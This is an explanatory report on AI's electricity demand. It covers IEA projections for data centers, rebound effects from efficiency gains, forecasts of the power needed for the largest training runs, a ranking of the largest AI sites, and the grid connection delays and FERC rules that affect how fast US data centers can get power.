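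In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centers would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. In November it raised the figure to about 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook*, double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) attributes the new figure to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they aren't yet in force (Evans, *IEA*, Carbon Brief, 2026).

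Doubling by 2030 takes growth of about 16% a year, close to the rate in 2025. But in the April projection, growth at AI-focused sites slows sharply, from 50% a year to 25%, and their electricity use reaches 465 TWh in 2030. If they kept growing by 50% a year, they would use almost 1,200 TWh by then, more than the November projection for all data centers.

The slowdown comes from limits on supply. The IEA bases its projection on how many servers manufacturers are likely to ship, not on how many questions people will ask. It expects AI chip shipments in 2030 to be 2.2 times those in 2025, with shortages of memory chips and electrical equipment and slow grid connections preventing faster growth. It considers the period after 2030 much less certain, because those shortages should ease while agents and other demanding uses spread.

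### The rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power was worth using in more places. Economists call this kind of increase in use a rebound effect. If each task needs a third as much electricity but people run twice as many tasks, total electricity use falls by a third instead of two thirds, so the rebound cancels half of the saving. In the Jevons paradox, the rebound is larger than the saving, so total use rises.

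Which case applies depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the price of a given piece of AI work falls by a factor of a, and the energy it takes falls by a factor of b. If demand has a constant price elasticity of ε, people buy a^ε times as much work, and

new electricity use = old electricity use × a^ε / b

If price and energy per task fall at the same rate, total electricity use rises when the price elasticity of demand (ε) is above 1. AI prices have been falling faster than energy per task, so the threshold is lower. Gundlach and colleagues found a 5.3-fold yearly fall in price on GPQA. If energy per task fell 3-fold over the same period, total electricity use would rise when ε is above 0.66. It would fall by 23% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 77% at an elasticity of 1.

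How much demand rises also depends on the source of the saving. Electricity makes up only about 7% of the cost of renting a GPU, so a new chip that did the same work at the same price with half the electricity would lower the cost of computing by about 3.5%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, demand would rise by only about 5%, and most of the electricity saving would remain. A method that halves the computing a task needs roughly halves the task's cost, which gives people a much stronger reason to use more.

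This calculation assumes that companies can get all the computing they want. When computing is scarce, a provider that frees up chips can use them to serve waiting customers, so the chips keep drawing power. A company short of power can likewise use the electricity saved by more efficient chips to run more of them. In both cases, greater efficiency increases the amount of work done, but the supply of chips and power still determines how much electricity AI uses.

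Hausfather considers AI a clear example of the Jevons paradox. Nvidia's chips do roughly 150 times as many calculations per unit of energy as they did in 2016, and he argues that if such gains were going to reduce AI's energy use, they would have done so already. His eight weeks of agent use took 170 kWh, and would have taken 950 kWh on hardware from 2020. He would probably have used agents less if they had needed that much electricity.

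But growth alongside efficiency doesn't prove that efficiency caused it. Providers' revenue grew fivefold while prices fell, which could be because demand responded strongly to price or because people were paying for things that no model could do a year earlier. Separating the two effects would require seeing how usage changes when the price of an existing model changes, and companies rarely change those prices. The evidence supports a large rebound but can't establish its size.

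The 2010s are the main counterexample. Use of digital services grew rapidly, but data centers' electricity use grew much more slowly. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, credits this largely to companies moving work from their own inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centers. AI developers can't repeat that saving because they already use such sites. The IEA reports that the best sites use only 10% to 20% more electricity than their computing equipment, compared with 50% to 70% more at older ones, so little overhead is left to remove. Further savings have to come from better chips, better models and fuller use of both.

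### Could efficiency leave power plants unneeded?

The energy analyst Amory Lovins thinks utilities are preparing for demand that may never arrive. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), he argues that AI's efficiency quadruples roughly every year, that its markets are unproven, and that many planned data centers will never open. He warns of hundreds of billions of dollars in unnecessary construction, much of it paid for by other electricity customers.

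An earlier forecast of computing's electricity use was badly wrong. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Many people believed it, and Lovins writes that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants.

Lovins was right that data centers would account for only a small share of growth in the world's electricity demand. He expected 5% to 10% up to 2030. Their share was roughly 8% in 2025, and the IEA projects slightly less than 10% for the rest of the decade. Electricity demand in the United States is also still growing modestly. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts an increase of close to 2% for 2026, the same as Lovins reported for 2024, though it now lists data centers among the main causes.

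He was also right to distrust developers' plans. By January 2026, companies had asked to connect more than 230 GW of large new loads to the main Texas grid, up from 63 GW in December 2024. That grid has never supplied more than 85 GW at once. Data centers made up about three quarters of the earlier requests. The IEA warns that only a limited and uncertain share of such projects will be built.

Lovins's point about efficiency has held up less well. A fourfold yearly gain in efficiency is plausible, but AI-focused data centers still used 50% more electricity in 2025. He also described inference as far lighter and more sporadic than training, which fits chat better than agents that run for hours.

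Efficiency could still catch up with demand later. The IEA expects gas turbines ordered now to arrive in about five years, and a power plant then runs for decades. New plants will therefore depend on demand after 2030, when the projections are least certain. Even for 2030, the Electric Power Research Institute's US estimates, which Mytton cites, range from 383 to 793 TWh. The difference equals a constant draw of 47 GW, or the output of nearly fifty large reactors. Mytton doubts the highest forecasts because companies have a strong financial reason to become more efficient.

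Losing funding for data centers may be a greater danger to the owners of new power plants than efficiency gains. The growth the IEA projects would require $3.9 trillion of investment in data centers from 2026 to 2030. That is more than AI companies can pay from their own funds, and lenders could withdraw if profits disappoint. Lovins recommends that regulators require data center developers to guarantee their power payments with bonds or insurance. This would protect other customers from a shortfall in those payments, whatever its cause.

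### What this means for training

Inference and training often compete for the same chips and power. Suppose a developer has 2 GW and uses half to serve customers and half for research and training. If customers use four times as many tokens while the energy per token falls to a third, serving them takes 1.33 GW and leaves 0.67 GW for research and training. If they use only twice as many tokens, with the same fall in energy per token, serving them takes 0.67 GW and leaves 1.33 GW. Customers also provide the revenue that pays for training, so a developer can't freely turn them away whenever it wants to train a larger model.

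Cheaper inference also lowers the cost of a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and of the examples that models write for other models, such as the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek took from R1. If energy per token falls threefold, the same electricity can produce 12 billion tokens of examples or three times as many attempts. A developer that expects more attempts to produce a better model has good reason to use the saving that way. If it does, the training run needs as much power as before.

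## How much power do the largest training runs need?

The training runs that produced Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025 are the most power-intensive with published details. xAI trained both models at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The site then had a peak capacity of about 150 MW, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute. Two years earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 had needed a cluster that drew 22 MW.

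Both figures cover the whole facility, including cooling. The Grok 4 figure is less certain because xAI was doubling the number of chips at Colossus around that time. The run used an estimated 0.31 TWh, which equals 150 MW for 86 days or 300 MW for 43 days.

Training DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek later developed into R1, took only about 3 MW. The model matched or beat the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 with about a tenth of the training computing. EPRI doesn't expect such savings to end the growth in power demand. Training methods for language models became about three times as efficient every year over the past decade, yet developers kept increasing the computing they used.

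### How the forecast works

The computing in a training run equals its power multiplied by the hardware's efficiency (calculations per unit of energy) and by the run's length. Power is therefore computing divided by the other two, and the yearly growth factors divide in the same way:

power growth = growth in training computing / (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in run length)

Epoch AI expects training computing to keep growing 4- to 5-fold a year. Leading AI chips have become about 1.4 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI expects runs to get 10% to 20% longer each year. With the middle of each range,

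4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.8

so the power of the largest run would grow 2.8-fold a year.

For recent years, the white paper uses 4-fold yearly growth in computing and a 26% yearly increase in run length, which gives 4 / (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27, close to the 2.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured directly for 2018 to 2025. The forecast is higher than the historical trend mainly because Epoch AI expects run lengths to grow more slowly, so developers would need more chips running at once.

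The published forecast comes from a simulation that draws each input at random from a range:

- Training computing grows 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9.
- Hardware efficiency grows by 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure is the average of two historical trends, 26% for a broad set of chips and 40% for the leading ones. The higher figure adds a one-time doubling, spread over five years, from training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.
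- Run length grows by 10% to 20% a year.

The median result is 2.6-fold growth in power, and 80% of results fall between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold. EPRI applies these rates to a trend line that stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025.

| Yearly growth in power | Largest run, start of 2028 | Largest run, start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 0.9 GW | 4.1 GW |
| 2.6-fold | 1.4 GW | 9.5 GW |
| 2.8-fold | 1.8 GW | 13.8 GW |
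| 2.9-fold | 2.0 GW | 16.4 GW |

The first and last rows give the headline forecast of 4 to 16 GW for the largest run in 2030. Both start well below Grok 3's 150 MW because Epoch AI fitted the trend to the five largest models at any time, then raised it only part of the way toward the record. A record run could therefore need more power than the trend predicts.

Other extrapolations fall in the same range. Ostrovsky projects 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, more than the largest power plant in the United States can generate (about 7 GW). A separate Epoch AI study found that the power of AI supercomputers had doubled every year, which would bring the largest one to 9 GW in 2030.

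According to the white paper, Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply this much power, and it isn't certain that such growth is feasible by 2030, especially near the top of the range. The 4 to 16 GW range is an estimate of what developers would need if they kept scaling up as they have, so the forecast would be wrong if they couldn't get that much power.

The formula also doesn't account for how its inputs affect one another. For example, a developer short of power would probably use more efficient chips to do more computing rather than to reduce the power its next run needs.

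### Why growth in computing matters most

Small differences in yearly growth compound over five years. If computing grows by a factor of 4.9 a year (the top of its range) rather than 3.6 (the bottom), the largest run in 2030 needs 4.7 times as much power. Going from one end of the range to the other changes the power needed by a factor of 1.9 for hardware efficiency and 1.5 for run length.

Even that estimate probably understates how much depends on computing, because its range reflects only how well past data fit the trend, not the chance that developers stop scaling at the old rate. EPRI considers a slowdown almost certain by the 2030s, either because costs become too high or because larger runs stop improving models enough to justify them. But the paper notes that the rate has held since 2018 despite large changes in how models work, which favors continued growth. Developers still have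 a reason to scale reasoning models, since their reinforcement learning also works better with more computing.

Chip sales provide a check on this input. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the worked example, the computing speed of the largest cluster has to grow 3.9-fold a year (4.5 divided by 1.15). At those rates, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing would multiply by about 1.6 every year and by 9 in five years. The share was around 1% in early 2025, based on a 100 MW run and the white paper's assumption of 10 GW for all AI data centers, so it could reach 9% or so by 2030. That seems possible for a rich developer, but the largest cluster can't keep growing so much faster than chip sales for long after that.

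### If runs cannot get longer

GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days, and Grok 3 may have taken about 120. Among recent large models, the longest training run a developer has disclosed is Falcon-180B's, at 180 days. If run length grows by 15% a year from 100 days in 2025, it will reach about 200 days in 2030.

Suppose instead that runs stay at 100 days. To keep computing growing 4.5-fold a year, developers would have to increase power 4.5 / 1.4 = 3.2-fold a year, and the largest run in 2030 would need twice as much power as in the worked example. If they could increase power only 2.8-fold, computing would grow 2.8 × 1.4 = 3.9-fold. Epoch AI considers both outcomes possible. The white paper's more cautious forecast uses the historical 2.2-fold trend partly because limits on run length might slow growth in computing instead of speeding up growth in power.

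Very long runs lose out to shorter ones that start later. Suppose a developer has to finish by a certain date and is stuck with the chips and methods it has when it starts. Starting later leaves less time, but the chips and methods will be better. If they improve by a combined factor of g per year, a run of L years achieves an amount proportional to

L × g^(−L)

which is largest when L = 1/ln g. Epoch AI uses 3-fold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold progress in chip performance per dollar. With g = 3 × 1.35 = 4.05, the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's central estimate. Its confidence interval runs from 6 to 14 months.

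Run lengths for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Competition may stop this growth earlier, because a company that trains for eight months gives its rivals time to release several models.

### The training runs of 2026

The forecast implies that the largest run in mid-2026 would need about 260 to 400 MW. This is hard to test because the leading companies don't publish how much power or computing they use to train their flagship models. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the computing used in the largest run had grown 4.2-fold in the year after Grok 4's release, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

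*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of 2026 and suggests Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example. The power follows in three steps:

1. An H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35% utilization, the middle of the range that EPRI gives for large runs, it completes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days.
2. The run therefore needs about 435,000 such chips.
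3. Each chip and its share of the facility draw about 1.5 kilowatts, for a total of 650 MW.

For Grok 3, the same method gives 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP from 100,000 chips in 120 days, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁶.

A company would more likely have used newer chips in 2026. Nvidia's B200 does about 62% more calculations per unit of energy than the H100, which lowers the estimate to 400 MW. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that to 200 MW. Doubling the length of the run would also halve the power. The forecast of 260 to 400 MW is consistent with these possibilities, but so are considerably lower and higher figures.

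Most models need much less. By the same method, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 50 MW for 100 days, or about 80 MW at lower utilization. McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that. Another forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, argues that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were probably the right size for training on 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size draws 150 MW, the same as the one that trained Grok 3.

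Comparing a run of the forecast size with a developer's total computing is one way to check whether it is plausible. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and about half of its computing that year went to research and training. A run at the forecast's median for mid-2026, 335 MW, would have used 35% of the capacity for research and training. If it lasted 100 days, it would have used just under 10% of a year's computing for those purposes. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 used almost the same share, 9.6%. OpenAI could therefore have done such a run without changing how it divides its computing, though these figures don't show that it did.

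The forecast has held for its first year and a half, but this is a weak test. Over that period, the lowest and highest growth rates give estimates that differ by a factor of only 1.5, which is less than the uncertainty about any single run in 2026.

### The largest sites

Power capacity is easier to estimate for data centers than for training runs, because cooling equipment is visible from space and developers need permits. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the following figures for IT power, which excludes cooling. The first three rows are the largest sites operating in November 2026. The list of planned sizes covers only the five largest.

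| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | not in the top five | |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | not given | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | not given | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
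| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | not given | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

Such an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle's 10% lead over Colossus 2 doesn't establish which is larger. The order could also change if the sites are compared by total facility power instead of IT power. To get facility power, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 for Amazon and by 1.4 for most other companies, which would put New Carlisle at about 1,240 MW and Colossus 2 at about 1,320 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* calls Colossus 2 the world's largest in a summary of a November report, but that report compares computing capacity, and a site with more efficient chips can do more computing with less power.

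These sites roughly match what their developers promised, although some took longer than expected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026 and would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s that year. In April it had the capacity of only about 560,000, so it almost certainly missed the February date. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its capacity at 1.475 million H100s by late November. Fairwater Wisconsin was due to be finished by September 2027, but Epoch AI now expects it to be finished in the second quarter of 2028.

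### Extending the record to 2028

Epoch AI found that the record IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Its June analysis found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the second growth rate by the first shows that computing per watt has improved about 1.4-fold a year, the same as the efficiency figure in the worked example.

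If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would double twice between November 2026 and mid-2028, from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW to about 4,100 MW of IT power. The largest plan that Epoch AI tracks, Fairwater Wisconsin, is for 2,263 MW, just over half of that. If Fairwater set the record in mid-2028, the doubling time would have lengthened to about eighteen months.

Errors in the estimates are unlikely to close a gap this large. Even if Fairwater were 1.4 times as large as Epoch AI thinks, it would have only about 3,200 MW. But sites that Epoch AI doesn't list yet could close the gap, because it lists a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a good chance of being finished. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. A company that matched the fastest of them could still start a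 site in early 2027 and have 1 GW running by mid-2028, though reaching 4 GW in that time would be much harder.

Existing sites can also grow beyond their current plans. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said in late November 2026 that a new high-voltage connection would bring almost 1 GW more power to Colossus 2. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's power supplier, had not confirmed the connection's size or date, and the last approval it had documented was for more than 100 MW. If all of the new power went to new chips and their cooling, it would add about 0.7 GW of IT power, but some of it might replace generators at the site.

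If the record falls behind the trend, a power shortage would be only one possible cause. A developer might be unable to buy enough chips or borrow enough money, or it might prefer three sites of 1.5 GW to one of 4.5 GW. Growth is also uneven. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend around the end of that year.

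Still, the gap is some evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI thinks planned sites are more likely to be finished late than early, and its June review concluded that the computing record was unlikely to grow faster than its trend through 2028. Single-site power will probably grow more slowly than it has since 2024, but the list of planned sites can't show why.

### Why a site is not a training run

A site's capacity is an upper limit on the power of a training run that takes place entirely there, but the run can use much less. Several companies can share a site, as Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI and Reflection do at Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Some of the chips may also be serving customers or running experiments while others train a new model. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they have the same operator or chip owner, whether or not a network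 connects them for joint training.

Developers sometimes build more capacity than one run needs so that they can decide later how to use it. EPRI cites the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon designed to be able to support a single enormous run for Anthropic. If no run of that size proves worthwhile, Amazon can use the chips for smaller models or for inference. Because the chips are so expensive, they are unlikely to sit idle after a run ends, so the site continues to need power.

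The largest training runs are forecast to need 260 to 400 MW of facility power each in mid-2026. Dividing by 1.3, the typical ratio of facility power to IT power that Epoch AI uses, gives 200 to 300 MW of IT power, which can be compared with the IT power of a site. New Carlisle could power three to five runs of this size at once.

That margin shrinks quickly if the forecast is right. By mid-2028, the largest run would need 1.0 to 2.6 GW of IT power, with a median of 1.7 GW. Fairwater Wisconsin could supply the median run only if Microsoft and OpenAI, which share the site, devoted about three quarters of its capacity to that run. It could not supply a run at the top of the range, so the developer would have to find a larger site, accept a longer run or connect several sites.

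## What slows the supply of power to data centers?

Companies planning large data centers in the United States typically want power within two years (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, they can wait up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Construction usually takes less time. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW.

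### From application to switch-on

Suppose a developer applies in January 2027 to connect a 1 GW data center and hopes to switch it on two years later. The grid operator or local utility first adds the new load to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and checks which equipment would overload. Where operators already have a formal process for large users, this study often takes about nine months, according to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* by the law firm White & Case. It describes orders issued in June 2026 by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which thinks the study should take no more than 60 to 90 days.

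If the study finds overloads, the utility has to add equipment before it can offer full service. The site needs transformers, which step down the high voltage of long-distance lines, and switchgear, which cuts off a circuit when something goes wrong. It may also need a new transmission line. Adding transformers and lines can take years, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), which mentions lines that need approval from 1,700 landowners.

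If the regional grid can't serve a data center without a new power plant, the data center also has to wait for that plant, which must go through a separate connection queue. Osmonbekov cites research from Berkeley Lab, a federally funded laboratory, showing that the median US power project that came online in 2025 took five years from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially. In 2005 the median was under 20 months, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

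Works in Progress blames much of the delay on how the queue works. Operators take requests roughly in order and charge little for a place, so developers file speculative requests, or several requests for the same project in different locations. Since 2000, developers have withdrawn 72% of requests. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo later studies, because the operator had assumed that the withdrawn project's developer would pay for some upgrades. One wind farm was already running when its share of upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million. Operators now reduce this problem by studying projects in groups and asking for larger deposits, but the backlog has kept growing.

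Gas turbines also have long waits. According to Epoch AI, a large combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to generate more electricity, takes 36 to 48 months from order to operation. Manufacturers' order books have since filled, and the IEA expects new orders to take about five years. Smaller simple-cycle turbines take 18 to 24 months.

Skilled workers are also scarce. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that shortages of labor and equipment threaten even high-profile projects backed by large technology companies. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities got out of practice at building during 25 years of little growth in demand.

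Many of these steps can run at the same time. The next table shows when each would finish if it started in January 2027.

| Step | Time needed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operator's study of the data center | about 9 months | October 2027 |
| Small gas turbines on site | 18–24 months | July 2028 to January 2029 |
| Building the data center, up to 1 GW | 1–3.6 years | January 2028 to August 2030 |
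| Large gas plant | 3–5 years | January 2030 to January 2032 |
| Typical new plant in the connection queue | 5 years | January 2032 |
| Power in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | up to January 2034 |

The developer could meet its January 2029 target if the existing grid has enough spare capacity. Otherwise, small on-site turbines are the only new source of power in the table that would arrive in time.

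### Enough electricity, but not at peak hours

Grid operators have to plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, such as hot afternoons when millions of air conditioners are running. For the rest of the year, much of the equipment sits idle. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid, run by ERCOT, went unused half the time, according to Works in Progress.

Two of the main sources appear to disagree about the American grid because they describe different times. Epoch AI writes that the grid has excess capacity, meaning in most hours of the year, while CSIS finds effectively no spare capacity at the national level, meaning during peak demand.

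CSIS also distinguishes a plant's rated capacity from its dependable capacity, the part planners can rely on at peak times. Rated capacity in the United States has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but much of the growth was wind and solar power that replaced coal. Using the percentages that PJM, the largest US grid operator, applies to each kind of plant, CSIS finds that dependable capacity has stagnated and may have fallen. The last column below applies the same percentages to a 1 GW data center.

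| Type of plant | Share of rated capacity that counts at peak | Rated capacity needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 1.1 GW |
| Coal | 84% | 1.2 GW |
| Gas | 78% | 1.3 GW |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 2.9 GW |
| Solar | 13% | 7.7 GW |

CSIS acknowledges that applying PJM's percentages to the whole country is rough. Solar panels, for example, help more to meet peak demand on a grid where it comes on sunny afternoons than on one where it comes on winter mornings.

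A region can lack dependable power plants, or it can have enough plants but too few transmission lines to carry their output to where it is needed. The second problem, called congestion, forces operators to run expensive local plants while cheaper ones elsewhere sit idle. Works in Progress puts the extra cost from congestion and similar inefficiencies at $11.5 billion in 2023, up 45% in a year.

PJM, the grid operator for an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, is short of power plants. It runs auctions in which plant owners commit to being available at peak times. In 2025 it couldn't buy enough capacity to meet its projected demand, and electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion for these commitments, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Yet many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting five years or more to connect to PJM's grid. Works in Progress cites an estimate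 that connecting 30% of them would have cut the cost of the auction by 63%. By that estimate, the slow connection process was a large part of why PJM was short of plants.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, connects power plants faster than any other US grid operator. It lets a plant start before the grid upgrades are complete if the plant agrees to turn off when the transmission lines are full. This arrangement, called connect and manage, lowers the price of electricity for most of the year, but a plant that has to turn off when the grid is under stress doesn't help meet peak demand. ERCOT still forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

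Keeping old coal plants open provides some relief. In 2023, analysts expected 70 to 100 GW of the US coal fleet to close by 2035, but utilities have since postponed many closures. A region has to replace the capacity of a closed plant before new plants can serve additional customers, so each postponement leaves more capacity for data centers. The relief is temporary because about 70% of the fleet is at least 40 years old.

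### Building power on site

A developer can avoid much of the wait by generating its own electricity. When xAI's first data center in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. CSIS notes that rented turbines like these cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large plant on the grid. xAI also started some turbines before it had permits, according to Epoch AI.

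Other developers plan to use on-site gas as a long-term supply. Meta's site in Louisiana will have two combined-cycle plants, and ExxonMobil has announced 1.5 GW of gas generation for data centers with no grid connection. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power, but describes this as a stopgap because grid power is cheaper on average and more reliable. A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines for when one breaks down or needs maintenance.

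On-site power would have to grow substantially to limit data centers' demand on the grid. Data centers took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025, according to an analysis by the insurance broker Howden cited in *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026). To keep that share through 2030 at current growth rates, they would need to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 GW, from off the grid. Howden considers this unlikely.

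Solar panels don't have the backlog that gas turbines do. Factories in the United States could make 55 GW of them a year by mid-2025, more than the country installs. But data centers also have to run at night. A sunny American site gets the equivalent of about five hours of full midday sun a day, so supplying 1 GW around the clock takes at least 24/5 = 4.8 GW of panels. At Epoch AI's figure of 30 square kilometers per gigawatt, the panels would cover about 144 square kilometers, more than twice the area of Manhattan. The site would also need at least 12 GWh of batteries to get through a 12-hour night, and gas turbines or more batteries for cloudy days.

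According to a 2024 report that Epoch AI cites, developers could build such sites across the US Southwest, with room for over 1,000 GW in total. The report's estimate from start to finish is about two years, but its breakdown allows for up to four, with one to two years for land and permits and one to two years for construction. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar.

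### Making room by using less at peak times

A data center that uses less power when demand peaks can draw on grid capacity that sits idle for the rest of the year. Norris and colleagues (2025), cited by Epoch AI, estimated that the existing US grid could take about 76 GW of new load if that load cut its electricity use by 0.25% over the year. That is roughly three quarters of the capacity of all US nuclear plants.

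Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW and its existing customers use 99 GW in the busiest hours. It has room for only 1 GW of new data centers if they can't cut back during those hours. It could connect 5 GW if they cut back whenever total demand would exceed 100 GW.

| Existing demand | Hours per year | Cut needed | Energy given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 GW | 10 | 4 GW | 40 GWh |
| 97 GW | 25 | 2 GW | 50 GWh |
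| 96 GW | 20 | 1 GW | 20 GWh |
| 95 GW or less | 8,705 | none | 0 |

The data centers give up 110 GWh of the 43,800 GWh they would otherwise use in a year, or 0.25%. In exchange, the grid can take five times as much new load. In general, the new load L that fits with a yearly cut of r satisfies

Σ max(0, D(h) + L − P) = r × 8,760 × L

where D(h) is existing demand in hour h, P is the most the grid can supply, and the sum covers all 8,760 hours of the year.

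Norris and colleagues found that a 0.25% cut would be spread over about 85 hours a year. The cut equals 22 hours at zero power, so a data center would reduce its draw by an average of 26% during the 85 hours. A 1 GW site would still draw about 740 MW. A 1% cut is four times as large but makes room for only 1.7 times as much new load, or 126 GW, because the additional load would reach the limit in many more hours.

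Interruptions cost little on average. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.7 kilowatts with its share of the facility, a 1 GW site produces about $1.2 million worth of computing an hour, or $10 billion a year. Losing the equivalent of 22 hours costs about $26 million. A developer that could start a year earlier by accepting interruptions would gain far more. Training runs can also pause, since operators already restart them when chips fail.

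But averages don't show whether a data center can cut its power use when the grid is short of power. People using a chatbot on a hot afternoon won't wait until evening, and a company that rents out chips may have promised its customers continuous service. Because a whole region cuts back at once, the company would have to move the work to another region. It could also run the chips on batteries or generators, which costs extra but reduces its use of grid power without interrupting computing.

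The 76 GW figure has weaknesses. A region can have spare capacity below its peak even when the lines to a particular site are full. Other customers will also use some of that capacity. Gramlich attributes only half of the current growth in US demand to data centers and the rest to electric vehicles, electric heating, manufacturing and other new uses. Epoch AI thinks the estimate may be too optimistic because nobody has tried anything like this at close to 100 GW.

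Some companies, including Google in Indiana and Tennessee, have agreed to use less power at peak times. But technology companies seem to mind being forced to do this more than they mind the interruptions. When PJM proposed in 2025 to require data centers to take part if too few volunteered, the companies objected that they would get worse service than existing customers.

### New rules for large users

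Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs a grid in the central United States, was the first to act. In January 2026, FERC approved its special process for users of 50 MW or more (Wright & Talisman, *The HILLs Have Ayes*, 2026). A large user that applies with designated power plants can get a study in 90 days. In June, Utility Dive reported that FERC had also approved SPP's interruptible service, which lets a data center use whatever transmission capacity is available for up to seven years while it arranges a full connection. In return, the data center must cut its power use during grid emergencies.

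On June 18, FERC ordered SPP, PJM and the four other regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. ERCOT is not among them. According to White & Case, FERC wanted them to:

- offer interruptible service while upgrades are under way, and permanent services for users that limit their draw
- make large users contribute to the cost of the grid and provide financial security, so that other customers don't pay for upgrades if a data center never opens
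- require applicants to disclose duplicate requests
- speed up studies of power plants built next to data centers, or within two substations of them

FERC also asked whether operators should have to consider cheaper alternatives to new lines. One is dynamic line ratings, which let a line carry more power when the weather keeps it cool.

Rules for on-site power became stricter in one respect. FERC found it unreasonable for large users to avoid transmission charges by subtracting their own generation from their demand. It reasoned that even a data center that draws no power from the grid relies on it for stability.

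PJM has had more difficulty. In June, FERC accepted its fast track for new power plants because the region urgently needs more capacity (Troutman Energy Report), but limited it to 10 large projects a year (FERC, 2026). PJM's board also wanted large users either to bring their own generating capacity or to accept cuts to their power on request (RTO Insider). But on October 9, FERC rejected most of that plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

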